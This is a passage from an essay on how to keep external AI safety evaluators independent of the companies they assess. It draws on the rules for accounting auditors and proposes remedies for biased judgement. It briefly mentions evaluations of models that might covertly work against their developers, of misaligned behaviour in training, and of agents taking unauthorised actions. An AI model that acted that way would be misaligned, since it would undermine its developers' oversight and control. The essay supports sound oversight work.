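OpenAI's November agreements are narrower. The table summarises what OpenAI and its assessors announced, as quoted by the blogger Zvi and in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

| Assessor | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months, with agreed claims, models and periods |
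| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest training run based on rewards | Narrower than METR proposed; the scope of a second assessment, on monitoring, is not final |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks, and no publication of results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Mainly serves OpenAI's own researchers |

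Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September that evaluators would get "employee-like access". Critics say these agreements don't provide it. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, said none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and only two seem able to talk to employees (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). If an employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

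That restriction creates a selection effect. OpenAI chooses the approved employees, though Apollo can suggest names, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. An engineer who thinks her team skipped a safety check may not be on the list, or may keep quiet if her employer will know she asked to speak. Even if Apollo carefully interviews everyone on the list, it may hear only from people OpenAI was comfortable offering.

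OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no standards yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. The agreements have some real protections. OpenAI can't demand a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how redactions weaken its conclusions. METR sets its own priorities within the training run it examines.

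The scope of the assessments is harder to defend. Zvi notes that none of the four checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which was a main purpose of embedded evaluators in Amodei's proposal. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired also called the terms inadequate and said they made it easy for OpenAI to hide things. The researchers have a grievance against the company, but they had worked closely with outside investigators and know what investigators need to ask for.

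Goodfire has an unusual potential conflict of interest that rules about individual staff wouldn't address. OpenAI considered buying it for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire turned the idea down, according to a report by The Information that Zvi cites. An evaluator whose owners might one day sell to the company it tests has much the same incentive as an employee hoping for a job there.

Better access makes an evaluator less dependent on what a company chooses to reveal, but it doesn't make a team's beliefs more varied, and months of working alongside company staff may make friendship a bigger source of bias. American law limits one of the risks for bank examiners by barring a bank's senior examiners from taking a job there for a year after they leave the regulator. METR and Apollo could write a similar cooling-off period into the contracts of the staff they embed, requiring a gap between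 assessing a company and working for it.

### The accountants' rules

The United States made its rules for auditors much stricter after the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001. Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved its misleading accounts while earning large consulting fees from the company, and some of Enron's finance staff had come from Andersen. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 banned auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit. It also created a public board that inspects audit firms and can read their confidential working papers.

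The Act's cooling-off rule covers people who leave an audit firm for its client. For example, if an auditor becomes a client's chief financial officer, her old firm can't audit that company if she worked on its audit within the year before the new audit begins. The firm would lose the client, so it has a reason to care where its staff go.

An equivalent rule for AI would cover someone who moved from METR to a senior post at Anthropic, but not someone who moved from Anthropic to METR. A separate Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rule covers people who leave a client to join its audit firm. They can't take part in or influence the audit of any period in which they worked for that client.

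At an AI evaluator such as METR, the equivalent rule would stop a former Anthropic engineer from assessing a model she had helped to train. She could still assess its successor, which her old team had trained without her. This would prevent her from evaluating her own work while letting METR use her knowledge. It would do much less to prevent bias from friendship, since her friends might have trained the successor. Companies also release new models every few months, so the restriction would soon stop mattering.

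Rotation deals more directly with friendship. The lead partner on an American audit and the partner who reviews it must leave the audit after five years and stay off it for another five. Five years is too long for AI, since METR only became independent in 2023. An evaluator with six people inside a company could replace two of them every six months. Nobody would stay longer than 18 months, and after the first six months, four of the six would always have at least half a year's experience there.

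Rotation adds costs because newcomers have to learn how the company works. In 2003 the US Government Accountability Office asked large accounting firms about the effects of requiring companies to change audit firms regularly, a more drastic step than changing partners. Nearly all of them expected the first year's audit to cost over 20% more. The firms had an interest in keeping their clients, but some increase is plausible. AI evaluators also have far fewer trained people to rotate than accountants do.

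The SEC also tests independence in appearance by asking whether a reasonable investor who knew all the relevant facts would conclude that the auditor could judge impartially. In British research funding, UKRI's *Conflicts of interest* similarly includes cases where someone's judgement "is seen to be impaired". An evaluator who passed every specific rule could still fail a test of appearance if, for example, she had shared a house for years with the head of the team she was assessing.

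Even this test works poorly for shared belief. The accountants' rules cover shares, jobs, families, fees and side business. They don't cover what an auditor thought about the energy industry before she audited Enron, and it's hard to see how they could. People broadly agree on what a set of accounts should show, but they disagree on whether loss of control is likely at all, so a regulator that tried to exclude evaluators for their opinion on it would be taking a side.

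### What lawmakers ask of AI evaluators

Legislation on AI evaluators mostly concerns whether companies use them and how to recognise a qualified one. California's SB 53, which became law in 2025, requires the largest developers to report how much third-party evaluators were involved in their assessments of catastrophic risk, but a developer can comply by reporting that it used none.

Two other Californian bills would have gone further. In its 2025 form, SB 813 would have let the state's attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models. To keep these bodies independent of the industry, the state would have written conflict-of-interest rules, including requirements to report on their board members and donors. Such reports might have answered some of the questions that critics raised in September 2026 about METR's funding. AB 1405, also from 2025, would have created a public register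 of AI auditors and a way to report misconduct by them. A register would help people look up who is assessing a company, but it would not show whether the assessors all think alike.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Companies that sign it agree to bring in independent outside evaluators for their most capable models. They can skip this if a model is similar enough to one they have shown to be safe, or if they search for a qualified evaluator and can't find one. The code's criteria for evaluators include expertise and good information security, but not a cooling-off period for people who used to work at AI companies.

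The exception for failed searches makes a strict definition of independence risky. If the EU disqualified anyone who had worked at an AI company in the past three years, more searches would fail, and some models might get no outside evaluation.

The code also calls for "appropriate" access without specifying what that means, as Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) pointed out in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. They proposed levels of access to fill the gap. This matters for independence because a company that can decide what access is appropriate can make it hard for an evaluator to find anything embarrassing.

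### Remedies for shared belief

An organisation could address beliefs its staff share by using mixed teams, pairing a believer with a sceptic, recording predictions in advance and having outsiders repeat the work. None of these measures requires proof that anyone on the staff is biased.

Some evidence suggests that researchers' beliefs can affect their results even when they use the same data. In one experiment, more than 70 teams of social scientists analysed the same surveys to test whether immigration reduces public support for welfare programmes. Nate Breznau and colleagues (2022) reported that the teams' answers varied widely and that the researchers' beliefs explained little of the variation. George Borjas and Breznau later reanalysed the experiment and found that teams with more favourable views of immigration tended to report more favourable effects, partly because of the statistical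 models those teams chose. The disagreement between the two analyses also shows how much results can depend on analysts' choices.

A mixed team doesn't need to be half outsiders if it listens to the outsiders separately. In the earlier example, 35 people whose errors have a correlation of 0.3 have an effective size of 3.1. A variant of this example replaces four of them with outsiders whose errors also have a correlation of 0.3 with one another but are unrelated to those of the other 31.

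1. If everyone's estimate counts equally, the effective size rises only to about 3.9, because the 31 outvote the four.
2. Taken separately, the 31 have an effective size of 31 / (1 + 30 × 0.3) = 3.1, and the four have one of 4 / (1 + 3 × 0.3) = 2.1.
3. If the team averages each group's estimates and then gives the two averages equal weight, the variance is (1/3.1 + 1/2.1) / 4, or about 0.2 of one person's variance. That is an effective size of 5.0.

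Four outsiders with a separate say therefore help far more than four who have to persuade a large majority. This result depends on the outsiders being about as accurate as the staff. If they know much less about AI, giving them half the weight could make the team's estimate worse. An evaluator could start with questions that outsiders can judge well, such as whether the evidence supports the wording of a conclusion.

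Pairing would put a competent sceptic on each assessment, with the right to see the evidence and publish a dissent. The METR and Redwood employees who tested OpenAI's monitoring came from different organisations, but not from opposite sides of the argument about AI risk. The sceptic's disagreement should also be sincere. In a 2001 experiment, Charlan Nemeth and colleagues found that groups produced more and better ideas when a member sincerely disagreed than when someone played devil's advocate.

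A sceptic may also be biased, because she may have built a reputation on dismissing AI risk and be unwilling to give it up. FRI's debates suggest that the pair might still disagree after months of work, but they could agree on what the agent did and where their interpretations differ. Readers would learn more from that than from a single joint verdict. The sceptic would need access to secrets, so the company would have to accept her, and it might prefer a sceptic who thinks its models are harmless.

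Recording predictions in advance makes it harder to reinterpret a surprising result. Before running an agent 200 times, for example, a team could write down how many unauthorised actions it expects and how many would lead it to recommend delaying the model. If it expected 30, found two and still recommended delay, it would have to explain why. The record would make it just as hard for a team to excuse a bad result to help a friend.

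Some evidence for the method comes from psychology. Some journals accept studies based on their question and plan, before anyone has results. Anne Scheel, Mitchell Schijen and Daniël Lakens (2021) found that the first hypothesis held up in 44% of such studies, compared with 96% of ordinary ones. Part of that gap may exist because researchers use advance acceptance for riskier hypotheses. But 96% is hard to believe unless researchers were also setting aside failed studies or adjusting hypotheses to fit their data.

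Plans made in advance work better for repeated tests than for investigations. When METR went into Anthropic to measure how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, it couldn't have known which documents it would find. But it could have collected a sealed forecast from each team member and published them all at the end. Outsiders could then have checked Greenblatt's later account of his forecast and seen what his colleagues had expected.

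Replication by outsiders is the most demanding remedy, and it helps only if they use their own methods. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, distinguishes between confirming that a developer carried out its assessment properly and testing the same claim with independent methods. If METR made a mistake in its choice of tasks, someone who only confirms its calculations will repeat the mistake, but a second team that designs new tasks might discover it.

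Companies have already tried testing each other's models. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic staff ran their in-house tests on OpenAI's public models, while OpenAI did the same to Anthropic's. A rival has less reason to be lenient, and it knows how such models work. But engineers at the two companies have similar training and some used to be colleagues, so the exercise is a better check on favouritism than on shared blind spots.

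Technology might allow more outsiders to audit AI models. AVERI, the audit institute that Miles Brundage founded, tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite without showing Google its questions or seeing the model's weights, the numbers that encode what the model has learned. According to MINT Lab's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), both sides approved the software, then sent the encrypted questions and weights into a secure computing environment at Google. Only AVERI could decrypt and grade the answers. In principle, even an auditor to whom Google would never give access to its secrets could run such a test.

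The pilot has limits as a check on bias. AVERI gave its report to Google confidentially and published no safety score. The method also suits fixed questions much better than an investigation of internal messages and training records. AVERI called it "double-blind", but the graders knew whose model they were testing. Hiding the company's name from the people who grade the transcripts would be easy to add and would directly address bias from friendship, share ownership and hopes of a job. It wouldn't work where the transcript itself reveals the company.

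An inspection board like the one accountants have may be more practical for redacted evidence. A few people with no ties to METR or the company could read the confidential version and say publicly whether it supports the conclusion. They would have to sign the same secrecy agreements as METR, and at least some should be people METR would not have thought of hiring.

### What each rule reaches and costs

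METR refuses company money, and Apollo accepts it only on certain terms. Both policies protect against pressure on the organisation as a whole, but neither directly addresses any of the five ways recruitment can distort findings. Recusal and cooling-off periods address individual employees' personal stakes. Only the remedies in the last four rows of the table do much about shared belief.

These remedies are also slower, partly because each additional person needs access. In the discussion under *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators*, a participant with inside knowledge recalled that it was hard to keep a model running for METR while Anthropic was rebuilding its systems. METR and Anthropic also kept changing their contacts. An evaluator with three weeks before a release might reasonably use paired sceptics and full replication only for its most consequential findings, and record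 predictions every time.

The entries below are judgements based on how each rule works, because nobody appears to have tested these rules on AI evaluators. "Partly" means the rule could reduce the bias but would leave much of it.

| Rule | Self-selection by belief | Shared training | Retained equity | Friendship and cultural capture | Prospect of a company job | Cost in expertise and speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
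| Refusing company payment and employee donations | No | No | No | No | No | Less money for staff, little delay |
| Charging fees that don't depend on the result | No | No | No | No | No | Almost none |
| Denying the company a veto over findings | No | No | No | No | No | Long negotiations, perhaps less access |
| Disclosing conflicts | No | No | Partly | Partly | Partly | Almost none |
| Recusal for financial interests | No | No | Yes | No | No | Loses some recent company staff on each assessment |
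| Recusal for family and close friends | No | No | Partly | Partly | No | High for a small team whose members know many company staff |
| Barring former employees from assessing their own past work | No | Partly | No | Partly | No | Loses the people who know that work best |
| Cooling-off period before joining an assessed company | No | No | No | No | Yes, while it lasts | May put off good applicants |
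| Rotating embedded staff | No | No | No | Partly | Partly | Newcomers need time to learn the company's systems |
| Hiding the company's name from graders | No | No | Partly | Partly | Partly | Some preparation, and impossible for many investigations |
| Mixed teams | Partly | Yes | No | Partly | No | Outsiders need training, and discussion takes longer |
| Paired sceptics | Partly | Partly | No | Partly | No | Few suitable people, and slower agreement on wording |
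| Predictions recorded in advance | Partly | No | Partly | Partly | Partly | A few hours for each assessment |
| Replication by outsiders with their own methods | Yes, if they hold different views | Yes, if they trained elsewhere | Partly | Partly | Partly | Up to double the work, usually too late for a release decision |
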